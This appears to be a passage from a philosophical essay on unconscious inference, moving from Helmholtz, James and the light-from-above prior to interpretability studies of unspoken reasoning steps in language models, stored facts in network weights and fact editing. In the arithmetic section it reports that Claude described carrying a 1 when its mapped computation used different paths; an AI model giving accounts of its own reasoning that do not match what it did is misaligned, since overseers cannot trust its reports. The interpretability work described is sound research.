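Both angles are about 0.09 radians, so the man is 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 metres tall and the doll is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 metres tall. According to modern versions of Helmholtz's theory, which Ludwig and Munroe describe, the visual system estimates distance from other cues and then infers size. If it gets the distance wrong, it should get the size wrong too. This happens in the Ponzo illusion, where two equal bars lie across a drawing of railway tracks that run into the distance. The upper bar looks farther away, so it also looks longer.

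James included the distant man among the supposed proofs of unconscious ideas, and replied that certain impressions directly excite a part of the brain whose activity brings a ready-made perception with it. The connection may be inborn or come from habit, but in either case, he thought, no inference takes place. His account differs less from unconscious inference than it seems to, because people can judge sizes at combinations of angle and distance they have never met before. A simple association between one impression and one size wouldn't allow this, so James's mechanism has to combine angle and distance roughly as multiplication would, though he could still deny that this is reasoning.

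James had a stronger case with colour. A pale grey patch on a pale green background looks reddish. One explanation was that we infer the red from a false premise. We assume that a green film covers everything, and something that looks grey through a green film must really be red. James thought the German physiologist Ewald Hering had refuted this. Hering explained such contrasts by the way activity in one part of the visual system affects activity in neighbouring parts, so nothing in the viewer has to represent a film. Size is harder to explain this way because the cues to distance can come from all over the scene.

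James also reported that Helmholtz and Wundt had since softened their claim and admitted that results like those of reasoning could arise without unconscious reasoning. This is only partly right about Helmholtz, who had been cautious from the start. In the 1860s he wrote that these processes are like inferences "in their outcomes". The philosopher Alex Kiefer points out in *Literal Perceptual Inference* that Helmholtz already doubted whether the word "conclusion", in its ordinary sense, applied to perception.

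Helmholtz did not give up the comparison later. In *The Facts of Perception*, an 1878 address that James cites in its printed version, he still appealed to "a kind of inductive inference". For example, someone who can bring back the same sensation whenever she moves her eyes back concludes that what she saw was there all along. Helmholtz said he now avoided the phrase "unconscious inference" because Schopenhauer's followers used it for an idea he found obscure. He added that the general premise of such an inference need not take the form of a proposition, since it builds up from experiences that the person has long forgotten. That makes the premise a standing state, similar to what James called a predisposition.

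### A bump or a dent

A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a picture of a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Most people see a bump. If they turn the picture upside down, they see a dent. Vision scientists explain this by an assumption that light comes from above.

We can treat the assumption as a prior, the probability a hypothesis has before the evidence comes in. Suppose the prior probability that light comes from above is 0.8, and that bumps and dents are equally common. A disc that is bright at the top then has a prior probability of 0.8 of being a bump and 0.2 of being a dent. By Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a bump by the likelihood ratio, as in the cyclist's case. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the disc is a bump, divided by its probability if the disc is a dent.

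The shading fits a bump and a dent equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds of a bump stay at 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the probability stays at 4/5 = 0.8. Suppose the viewer then opens her other eye, and the slight difference between the two views favours a dent six to one. The likelihood ratio is now 1/6, so the odds of a bump fall to 4/6 and the probability falls to 0.4.

A mechanism that contains no probabilities could receive the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, add 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4), and report a bump if the sum *s* is positive. We could then calculate the probability of a bump as 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

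| Evidence | Odds by Bayes's rule | Sum in the mechanism | Probability of a bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading alone | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1.386 + 0 = 1.386 | 0.8 |
| Shading and the second eye | 4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.667 | 1.386 − 1.792 = −0.406 | 0.4 |

The two methods always agree, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. So even if someone's judgements of bumps and dents follow Bayes's rule exactly, we can't tell from them whether she has a premise about light or just a mechanism with a constant in it.

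If the constant represents anything, what it represents depends partly on how it connects to the rest of the mechanism. It works as an assumption about light only if the mechanism adds 1.386 when the disc is bright at the top and subtracts it when the disc is bright at the bottom. A mechanism that added 1.386 for every disc would favour bumps whichever way up the picture was. That would be an assumption about shape, that things usually bulge outwards, which vision scientists think people also make.

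Once the number has the right connections, it meets two of Harding's three conditions for a representation fairly well. The mechanism uses it, and in a room lit from the floor, it would lead to the mistakes we would expect from a false belief about light. The third condition, carrying information, is harder to meet. A number that never changes can't carry information about where the light is now. At most it carries information about where light usually comes from, and only if it would have been different in a world lit from below. Dienes and Perner would also want it to have at least one other possible state, so it matters a great deal whether experience can change the assumption.

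### Learning by touch

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, found that touch can change the direction of light that people assume. People first judged shaded discs by sight, which revealed the direction each person assumed. They then touched the objects they were looking at, using a device that pushes back against the finger. The shapes they felt fitted light from a different direction, so some discs that had looked like bumps felt like dents. When people went back to judging by sight alone, the direction they assumed had shifted slightly towards the direction that fitted what they had felt. The shift carried over to a task in which they judged how light or dark surfaces were.

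The second task matters more for our question than the size of the shift. Judging how pale a surface is also depends on where the light comes from, since a dim patch may be a dark surface that faces the lamp or a pale one that faces away from it. If people had one constant for shape and another for lightness, feeling a dent would be a reason to adjust only the first. A change in both suggests that one state underlies both judgements, as Davies's common-cause condition requires of a shared premise. A shared state is also easier to interpret, because a change that affected only bumps and dents might concern shape, while one that also affects lightness in the matching way probably concerns light.

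Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, used a similar procedure to find out what makes people learn. Each person judged discs at 24 orientations, eight times each, and then received hours of feedback consistent with light coming from 30 degrees to one side of the direction they had assumed. Eleven people looked with one eye and identified the shapes by touch. Another eleven, who could also see the true shapes in depth with both eyes throughout the exploration, learned much less despite having more information.

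The experimenters suspected that people need to make a mistake before they can learn. Someone who can see in depth from the start never mistakes a dent for a bump, so touching it corrects nothing. They tested this on ten more people, who used only their eyes but got depth information only at the moments when a finger would have touched an object. These people learned as much as those who had looked with one eye and used touch.

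We would expect a premise to change when it leads to an error, and this one does. But an adjustable constant could change in the same way, if every surprise moved it a little towards the value that would have given the right answer. The experimenters also fitted a Bayesian model to each person's judgements. The fits were very good, but for the reason given above they can't distinguish a premise from an adjustable constant.

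Other experiments found limits to how widely the assumption is shared within the visual system. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, training by touch again changed where people assumed the light came from when they judged shapes, but not when they searched for a target among other shaded objects. Searching may depend on an earlier stage of vision with its own bias. Cavanagh describes an even narrower effect, in which repeatedly watching one object knock another away makes later collisions look less like one object causing the other to move, but only if they fall on the same part of the retina.

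The assumption also depends on circumstances. *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* reports that after a few hours of training, people assumed that red light came from roughly overhead and green light from a direction shifted by 10 degrees. In the 2010 experiments, the effects persisted in the laboratory during the following week, though people had presumably spent most of that time under ordinary overhead light. In *Gravity-dependent change in the 'light-from-above' prior*, Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018) tested seven men in various positions and found that the assumption varied with their orientation to gravity.

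So people's assumption about light can take different values for different directions and situations, much as someone can know that the window is on the left in one room and on the right in another. This makes it a better candidate for a representation than a single fixed number, although some visual tasks apparently can't use it.

### The same machinery under two descriptions

The philosopher Nico Orlandi thinks such assumptions are biases in the wiring of the visual system, not premises, and that defenders of unconscious inference exaggerate how much guessing vision requires. In *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit*, Gładziejewski explains Orlandi's argument that images of natural scenes contain many recurring patterns, and that a visual system attuned to these patterns can respond correctly without searching through hypotheses about what might have caused them. Its internal states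 respond only to their immediate causes, and in Orlandi's words they "do not model distal or absent conditions".

The shaded disc gives unusually few clues to its shape. In an ordinary room, a cast shadow or a second eye would usually settle whether something is a bump. People still see a definite shape when those clues are missing, so some bias must account for it. Orlandi can also accept the results with touch, since experience can alter wiring. Even if one piece of wiring affects both perceived shape and perceived lightness, Orlandi can say that it is a shared bias and not a statement about light. Davies's condition can show that there is one state here, but we need a theory of representation to determine whether that state has content.

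Ludwig and Munroe reach a similar conclusion by considering what inference requires. They argue that such inferences either start a regress or are unnecessary, and that the visual system lacks the concepts it would need to make them. To infer the man's height, it would have to understand angle, distance and multiplication. But someone who has the concept of an angle can use it for many purposes, such as cutting a cake into equal slices, and nobody supposes that the visual system can do that.

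They prefer to call visual processes "ratiomorphic", a term from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The causal steps of a ratiomorphic process match the steps of a piece of reasoning, but nothing in the process has to mean what the reasoning means. The mechanism that adds 1.386 is an almost perfect example.

Kiefer defends the opposite view, that perception involves inference in the full sense. He takes inference to be a change of view that makes a set of commitments more coherent while altering them as little as possible. On his account, the premises don't need to be structured like sentences, and his permissive version of the taking condition allows inference to be unconscious.

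One of his examples is a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit is on or off and stands for a hypothesis, such as that there is a bump at a certain place. The unit adds up its inputs and a constant of its own, and turns on with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the total. Hinton and Sejnowski showed that this can be read as Bayes's rule, with the evidence in the inputs and the prior in the constant. A bump unit with a constant of 1.386 would be on 80 per cent of the time if the evidence was neutral, and 40 per cent of the time if the evidence favoured a dent six to one.

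These are the same numbers as before, from the same addition. Kiefer's literal inference and Orlandi's wired bias could therefore be the same mechanism, and no measurement of the bump unit alone would show which description is right.

Kiefer replies to Orlandi that we should look at the whole network. A unit may stand for a bump because, like a mark on a map, it has a place in a structure that corresponds to the structure of the world. The same structure could also model absent things, as when people dream or imagine. Ludwig and Munroe object that a map represents a city only because someone uses it to find their way. Two rows of parked cars can match car for car without either row representing the other.

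Kiefer attributes the inference to the person herself, not to an isolated part of her, so he doesn't need a little man to read the map. But then what she knows should presumably affect what she sees. Cavanagh points to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. People who know that the lines are equal still see one as longer. Kiefer cites evidence that activity in higher areas of the brain modifies early visual processing, and he could say that the knowledge is present but outweighed. That reply becomes hard to believe, though, if even complete certainty that the lines are equal doesn't change how they look at all.

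Even if Kiefer is right, the light assumption may not be a represented premise. His argument requires only that the transitions between representations count as inferences. He says it doesn't matter for this purpose whether "light comes from above" is a standing belief or one of Stich's subdoxastic states. In the 1983 network, a unit represents the bump, while the prior helps move the network from the shading to the bump, and so plays the same role as the rule that Achilles kept trying to write down for the Tortoise.

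### Explicit and implicit priors

Predictive processing, a more recent theory, leaves room for both possibilities. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to correct its hypotheses about the world. Gładziejewski argues that two kinds of mechanism go under this name. Some contain an explicit model, with separate parts that stand for possible causes of the input and together generate predictions. Others only process their input with a bias that suits the patterns that usually occur. They "predict" those patterns implicitly, without having a part that stands for a cause.

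For the disc, an explicit model would include an active estimate of where the light is at that moment. The estimate would start near "above", and the brain would use it to predict the shading of each object and revise it when the predictions failed. An implicit prior would instead work like the fixed constant. It would make a disc that is bright at the top look like a bump, but no state in the brain would represent where the light was. In either case, the brain could combine the prior with the evidence without representing the rule for doing so. Gładziejewski thinks that even the explicit mechanisms follow Bayes's rule only approximately, and without storing it.

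A picture of two discs, one bright on the left and the other bright on the right, could help to tell these apart. The assumption that light comes from above doesn't favour a bump or a dent for either disc. If the brain dealt with each disc separately, each would look like a bump half the time, and the two would appear to have opposite shapes in about half of all viewings. If it used one estimate of the light's direction for the whole picture, they would always appear opposite, because light from the left makes the first a bump and the second a dent, and light from the right does the reverse.

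People in the 2010 experiments looked at four discs at a time and generally saw discs with opposite shading as having opposite shapes. This favours a single estimate of the light but isn't conclusive, since the interpretations of discs with opposite shading might simply inhibit each other. An active estimate of the light should have effects beyond the discs. If someone's view of the discs flipped, so that the bumps became dents, a grey wall in the same picture should also start to look paler or darker, depending on which way it faced.

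Cavanagh (2025) says that very little is yet known about how visual inferences work. He regards them as the stages in a neural network's processing that reach decisions about ambiguous input, and he expects to find equivalent computations in artificial networks. On that view, both of Gładziejewski's mechanisms make inferences, but only one contains anything that represents the light.

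## Multi-step questions answered without written steps

Hamilton thought of Ben Lomond and then of the Prussian schools, but nobody could look inside his head to check whether a thought of the German had linked them. Language models produce the same kind of gap, and researchers can look inside them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing "Texas", the natural link between the two cities.

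Let *s* map a city to its state, and let *c* map a state to its capital. The answer is *c*(*s*(Dallas)) = *c*(Texas) = Austin. The bridge fact is that Dallas is in Texas, and researchers call Texas the bridge entity.

A network could get from Dallas to Austin by two routes. On the two-step route, it first works out *s*(Dallas), so that something in its activations stands for Texas, and then finds that state's capital. On the direct route, it goes straight from Dallas to Austin, perhaps because the two names appeared together often enough in training. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) raises the possibility of a more general direct route, in which a model encodes the combined relation "capital of the state containing" as a single step. People do something similar when they remember who a friend's grandmother is without thinking about which parent connects them.

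### Swapping Texas for California

We can tell the two routes apart by replacing the model's activity for Texas with its activity for California. The two-step route should then lead to Sacramento, while the direct route should still lead to Austin. If the model uses both, the answer depends on which is stronger. In the invented scores below, the two-step route gives 6 points to the capital of whichever state is active, and the direct route gives its points to Austin.

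| Routes at work | Austin before the swap | Austin after | Sacramento after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step only | 6 | 0 | 6 | Sacramento |
| Direct only (3 points) | 3 | 3 | 0 | Austin |
| Both, with a weak direct route (3 points) | 9 | 3 | 6 | Sacramento |
| Both, with a strong direct route (7 points) | 13 | 7 | 6 | Austin |

In the last row, the answer stays the same even though nearly half of Austin's original score came through Texas. So an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignores the bridge, though a changed answer does show that the model can use it.

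In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) carried out this swap on Claude. They first mapped the computation using a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The method replaces parts of the original model with a more readable model that has 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. On the map for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features favoured Austin. The map also contained a shortcut that reached Austin without the Texas features.

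A map of a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude answered with something other than a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

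This rules out the direct route as the whole explanation. It doesn't show how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes, partly because the researchers suppressed features by pushing them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which does more than remove them. But the two routes clearly can coexist. Hamilton could likewise have had both a direct association between the mountain and the schools and an unconscious thought of the German, a possibility that neither he nor Mill considered.

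Another of their experiments comes closer to an unspoken premise in everyday reasoning. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain below her right ribs, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, though the prompt didn't mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder. A doctor who asked about the woman's eyesight would give preeclampsia as her reason, and features for that diagnosis helped produce Claude's suggestion.

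Lindsey and colleagues say that their maps gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successes they published show that a model can use an unwritten bridge, but we need studies of many questions to find out how common this is.

### Early tests on many questions

In 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity, which links the two steps, is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they checked whether he became more prominent in the model's internal activity when the prompt described him rather than someone else.

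For the second step, Yang and colleagues compared the model's answer to the full prompt with its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model uses the same stored information about his mother in both cases, the answers should agree, even when both are wrong. They checked this measure against prompts that gave her name away, where the model could copy the answer without using that stored information. They describe the evidence as indirect. We would expect the answers to agree if the model used the bridge, but they would also agree if it reached the same name by two separate routes.

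Eden Biran and colleagues asked why models so often fail at multi-step questions. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the performer is John Lennon and the spouse is Yoko Ono. The model identifies Lennon in its early layers and starts working out who his spouse is only in later ones. By then it may have passed the layers that hold the necessary knowledge.

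They tested this by copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. For up to 66 per cent of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Because success with any copy counts, this figure doesn't estimate how well one fixed repair would work. Still, the result suggests that many failures occur because the bridge appears too late, rather than not at all.

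A model could still reach a right answer by the direct route. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model could give just because Johansson is American. They therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, they found that models could still sometimes combine facts silently. The models' success depended strongly on the type of bridge entity, and they did much better when they wrote out the steps.

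### A bridge in 455 questions out of 500

A more recent method lets a model describe its own activations. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) copy the activations from one point in a network and insert them into a new prompt that asks the same network what they mean. The untrained version only rescales the activations. The trained version also adds a fixed list of numbers, called an adapter, learned from examples about Wikipedia topics. The adapter leaves the network unchanged.

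They applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with questions such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly at once and whose bridge entity, here Plato, it could name when asked separately, which left 12 per cent of the original collection. In a sample of 500 of these questions, the trained adapter found the bridge entity in 455 (91.0 per cent) and the untrained method in 282 (56.4 per cent).

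A single mention of the bridge entity, at any layer and any token, counted as a success. A twelve-token prompt yields 3,840 descriptions (12 tokens × 32 layers × 10 descriptions at each point), so a few mentions could be chance. But where both methods succeeded, 4.26 per cent of the adapter's descriptions named the bridge entity, which would be more than 160 out of 3,840. The mentions also typically began only after the words that identify the entity. In the prompt about Plato, for instance, nothing before the word "Republic" identifies him.

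A subtler problem is that the network describing the activations also stores the fact that Plato wrote *The Republic*, so it might produce "Plato" from activations that carried only "author of *The Republic*". Linear probes are less open to this objection because they have little room to store such facts, and they still found the bridge entity in 85.6 per cent of the questions. So there is good evidence that the bridge was usually present. But the experiment read the activations without changing them, so it doesn't show that the model used its representation of Plato to reach the answer "Athens".

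A failure to find the bridge is also hard to interpret, because the result can depend on the method. Cárdenas Piepereit (*Before the Word*, 2026) gave three small models descriptions of objects without their names. Comparing activations and copying them between prompts both revealed information about the missing name, but a method similar to the untrained one used by Pepper and colleagues performed near chance.

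*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the model uses the bridge, by looking for the attention heads that carry it. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information from one token's position to another. The test compares a question about the bridge alone, the full two-step question, and a question that supplies the bridge and asks only for the second step. A head that carries the bridge should matter for the first two but not the third. If it matters for all three, it probably does something more general. In one example, which used a question in Korean, inserting activity from the layer containing such a head into another prompt made the model write "Australia", the bridge entity.

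### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, built an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each leading from one entity to another. A network with eight layers learned all of these facts. It also practised two-step questions, but these used only 38,000 of the facts, and the other 2,000 never appeared as either step.

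They then tested it on new two-step questions. They also trained a "looped" network, which runs its layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Correct | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | Reliable, but only later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84% |

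The ordinary network had learned every fact, but it failed whenever a question's second fact had not appeared in its practice questions. The researchers could read the intermediate answer from the activations by the fifth layer, so the failure did not come from that step.

The researchers replaced the network's activity for the bridge entity with activity for the same entity that came from a different fact. Once the network had learned to handle new questions, it still answered correctly after this swap, but random noise in the same place made it do worse. So the second step depended on this activity, which had a form the step could use whichever fact it came from.

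Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to the upper layers. In the Dallas example, suppose a network learns the single fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. Given the word "Texas", its lower layers retrieve "Austin" and its upper layers only pass this on. In the two-step question, Texas first appears partway up, so the upper layers have to retrieve the capital themselves, and they have learned to do this only for facts that came second in practice questions. When the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented as internal activity, the network did better on the questions it had been failing. The looped network avoids the problem by sending the bridge back through the layers that already store the fact.

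Here the bridge is clearly present but doesn't lead to the answer. This complicates the idea that a network either knows a fact or doesn't. By Davies's common-cause condition, the ordinary network doesn't have a single state for the capital of Texas, because it can find the answer from the word "Texas" but can fail to find it from its own activity for Texas. The cyclist would be in a similar position if she could say that rails are slippery when someone mentioned rails, but couldn't use that knowledge when rain merely brought rails to mind.

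Findings about other networks fit this explanation. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that a model must be trained on two-step examples as well as single facts to reason silently. Models also have trouble silently combining two facts learned from different paragraphs. Writing out the steps should help for much the same reason as the loop does, because a written "Texas" re-enters the model at the first layer.

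### Arithmetic with and without middle steps

Factual questions always leave some doubt about what a model has memorised. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic instead in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a small network on problems such as *a* = 4 + 6, *d* = *a* + 5, *c* = 1 + *d*, and asked it for the last value without written working.

When every line built on the one before, the network solved all the new problems of up to five steps, the longest it had trained on. It also solved 99 per cent of those with six steps and nearly 90 per cent of those with seven. To find out whether it stored the intermediate results, the researchers changed the first two lines to *a* = 4 + 1 and *d* = *a* + 10, which still leaves *d* at 15. Copying activity from the altered problem into the original made little difference beyond the point where the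 network had worked out *d*. The same copying had a much larger effect when the change altered *d*. So the network was passing on the value of *d*, and the later steps used it.

A second network, trained on problems whose lines came in any order, learned a different method. Take *a* = 6 + 2, *b* = *a* − 3, *c* = 4 + *b*. You can get *c* without working out *a* or *b*, by adding and subtracting the numbers in order: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This fails if the second line is *b* = 3 − *a*. Then *c* is −1, and to get it from a single string of numbers, you have to change the signs of both 6 and 2. On five-step problems in the usual order, the network was right 92 per cent of the time if no line subtracted a variable, 20 per cent if one did, and 4 per cent if two did. Such lines barely reduced the accuracy of the network that stored middle results.

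Large models made similar errors. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent as more lines subtracted a variable. Lin and colleagues conclude that large models probably rely on shortcuts too. The errors make that a reasonable inference, but they didn't intervene inside these models, and the models all date from 2024.

A shortcut can still contain representations. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path produces a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

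When they asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The map of its computation again showed the two paths, not this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If we used its explanation to identify its unspoken premises, we would look for a carried 1, which played no part in the process the researchers found.

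The feature for 6 and 9 also helped Claude outside explicit sums, when it gave the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, Claude answered 1998. One state thus supports conclusions in very different settings, as Davies requires of a shared premise, but Claude doesn't mention any such rule when it explains how it adds.

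### Which tasks have a bridge

| Task | Is the bridge present? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas | Yes | Yes, alongside a shortcut |
| Factual questions that Llama answered correctly | Usually | Untested in the adapter study |
| Artificial questions with a practised second fact | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial questions with an unpractised second fact | Yes | No, and the answers are wrong |
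| Arithmetic with lines in a fixed order | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic with lines in any order | Probably not | The errors suggest a shortcut |
| 36 + 59 | There is a rough total and a last digit, but no sign of a carried 1 | The last-digit feature affects answers in a related task |

Easy questions are the hardest to classify because a model may be able to answer them without the intermediate step. For example, a model can complete "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is" with "Leopold". It may first identify Anna Maria Mozart, but texts about Mozart mention his father so often that it could also link the two directly. Finding a representation of her in the activations wouldn't show whether the model used it. Researchers would have to replace it with a representation of another composer's mother and see whether the answer changed. Even if the answer stayed "Leopold", the original representation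 might still have contributed.

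## Knowledge and dispositions stored in the weights

The experiments on two-step questions tested whether a network's activations represented the missing step. But the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas has to come from the weights, which store it even when the network is processing something else. Weights affect an answer only by turning one set of activations into the next, so some activity always occurs between question and answer. The question is whether any of that activity has to represent a premise stored in the weights for the premise to affect the answer.

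Goldstein and Levinstein, like Chalmers, treat a model's weights as the store of what it has learned, much as O'Brien and Opie treat the brain's connections. It is harder to say what would make a particular premise part of that store.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in some networks no part of what is stored corresponds to any particular premise. They trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether 16 propositions were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 connections and five adjustable constants, or 73 numbers in all. They encoded "Dogs have fur" as 11000011 for dogs, followed by 00001111 for fur. They stopped training once the output was above 0.9 for the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for the six false ones.

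Each answer depends on many of the 73 numbers, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Network B's numbers differed from Network A's throughout, whereas adding a sentence to a written list leaves the other sentences unchanged.

They contrast this with how we ordinarily think of beliefs. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he concludes the butler is lying. He could have drawn this conclusion from either fact or both, and we assume there is a right answer about which he used. In Network A, they argue, it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition helped to cause an answer and another didn't. If human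 memory works the same way, there are no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily talk about, but they leave open whether it does.

If it does, there may be no answer to whether the cyclist relied on the premise that the rails are slippery or on the one about the groove, even for someone who knows everything about her brain.

One reply is that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" has the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last for years, while this pattern exists only when the proposition is at the input. Their objection is fair for beliefs, though an unspoken premise might need to be active only for a moment. However, someone has just presented the proposition to the network, so it is hardly an unspoken premise.

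Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that a belief doesn't need its own separate part of a network to have a causal role, since something spread over many connections can still be a cause. In her analogy, geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the particular structure that makes up the gene doesn't appear in the laws of biochemistry. She suggests that a network's standing beliefs may be explained by its weights and learning history, and its active beliefs by the current activity of its hidden units.

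Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a counterexample, a network in which a single representation can come or go although it is spread over shared connections. A simpler case with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 1, and counts any positive output as "true". The input for fact A is (1, 1), which gives 2 + 1 = 3. The input for fact B is (1, −1), which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Both weights contribute to both answers, but we can divide them into two layers:

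(2, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5).

The first layer gives 3 for A and 0 for B, and the second gives 0 for A and 1 for B. Subtracting the second layer changes both weights and lowers the network's answer for B from 1 to 0, but its answer for A is still exactly 3. So even when two facts share every connection, the network can use one without using the other.

The division is this clean because the two inputs are orthogonal (multiplying them term by term and adding gives 0). Network A's inputs are not, and it also has a hidden layer, so Ramsey and colleagues could reply that its contents can't be separated so neatly. They concede that someone might yet discover a hidden way to separate them, and that this would seriously undermine their argument.

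Network A may also not have stored 16 propositions in the first place. Ramsey and colleagues report that it correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales" without training on either, which they take as evidence that such networks can generalise. But their codes allow a shortcut. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs contain at least four 1s, while those for scales, fins and gills contain two. A network could get everything right, including the two new propositions, by accepting features with four or more 1s for cats and dogs and features with fewer for fish. "Fish have eggs" fits too, because the code for eggs has three. We don't know whether Network A used this rule. If it did, we can learn little about networks that really store facts from the difficulty of finding "dogs have fur" in its weights.

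### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Language models store far more, and researchers have tried to change their facts one at a time. The best-known attempt, by Kevin Meng and colleagues, dates from 2022 and used GPT-J, a model that is small and old by today's standards. Their method of finding a fact, called causal tracing, has three steps, which Chalmers describes:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the researchers record its activations.
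2. They run it again but scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. They put the recorded activations back in one place at a time and see which of them restore "Paris".

The last activations before the answer matter most, as expected, followed by certain activations in a middle layer. The researchers then adjusted the weights of that layer until the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, which nobody had trained it to do.

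A bare link from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Rome" wouldn't obviously produce the travel advice, so the edit changed something that supports more than one conclusion. That goes some way towards meeting Davies's common-cause condition.

Edits to a model's weights don't generalize very far. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". Edits are also sensitive to wording. Chalmers reports that models treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. He concludes that the method doesn't seem to have found a robust representation of the proposition.

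The failure to recall the fact in reverse is the less damaging of the two. Although a proposition has no direction, people often recall it more easily in one direction than the other. Many people who can name the capital of Burkina Faso would hesitate if asked which country has Ouagadougou as its capital. Rome also has other towers, so a model could believe the new fact and still name one of them. A fairer test would be whether the edit makes "the Eiffel Tower" a more likely answer than it was before. The failure across wordings is harder to excuse, because someone fluent in French and English who learns that a cheese has gone off will avoid it even if the label says *fromage*.

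Even so, a failed edit is primarily evidence about the edit. The model may have stored the original fact in several places, or in one place that the researchers only partly changed. The network that learned about 2,000 artificial entities makes this more plausible, since it could retrieve some facts by one route but not by another. If an edit to such a model changed only one route, the model would store two conflicting locations for the Eiffel Tower, much as David Lewis had two incompatible maps of the area around Nassau Street.

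Chalmers (2025) still lists fragility among the method's limitations. He adds that it handles one fact at a time, that each fact takes a lot of computation, and that so far it covers only belief or knowledge, not goals or probabilities. Causal tracing also provides little direct evidence about weights, since it works by restoring activations. The edit is the part of the procedure that changes a standing state.

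### Models trained to gamble

Training can also give a model a disposition without giving it any new fact to state. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to choose risky options then described themselves as risk-seeking, though the training data contained no descriptions of the model. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* reports that the training set had 288 multiple-choice questions.

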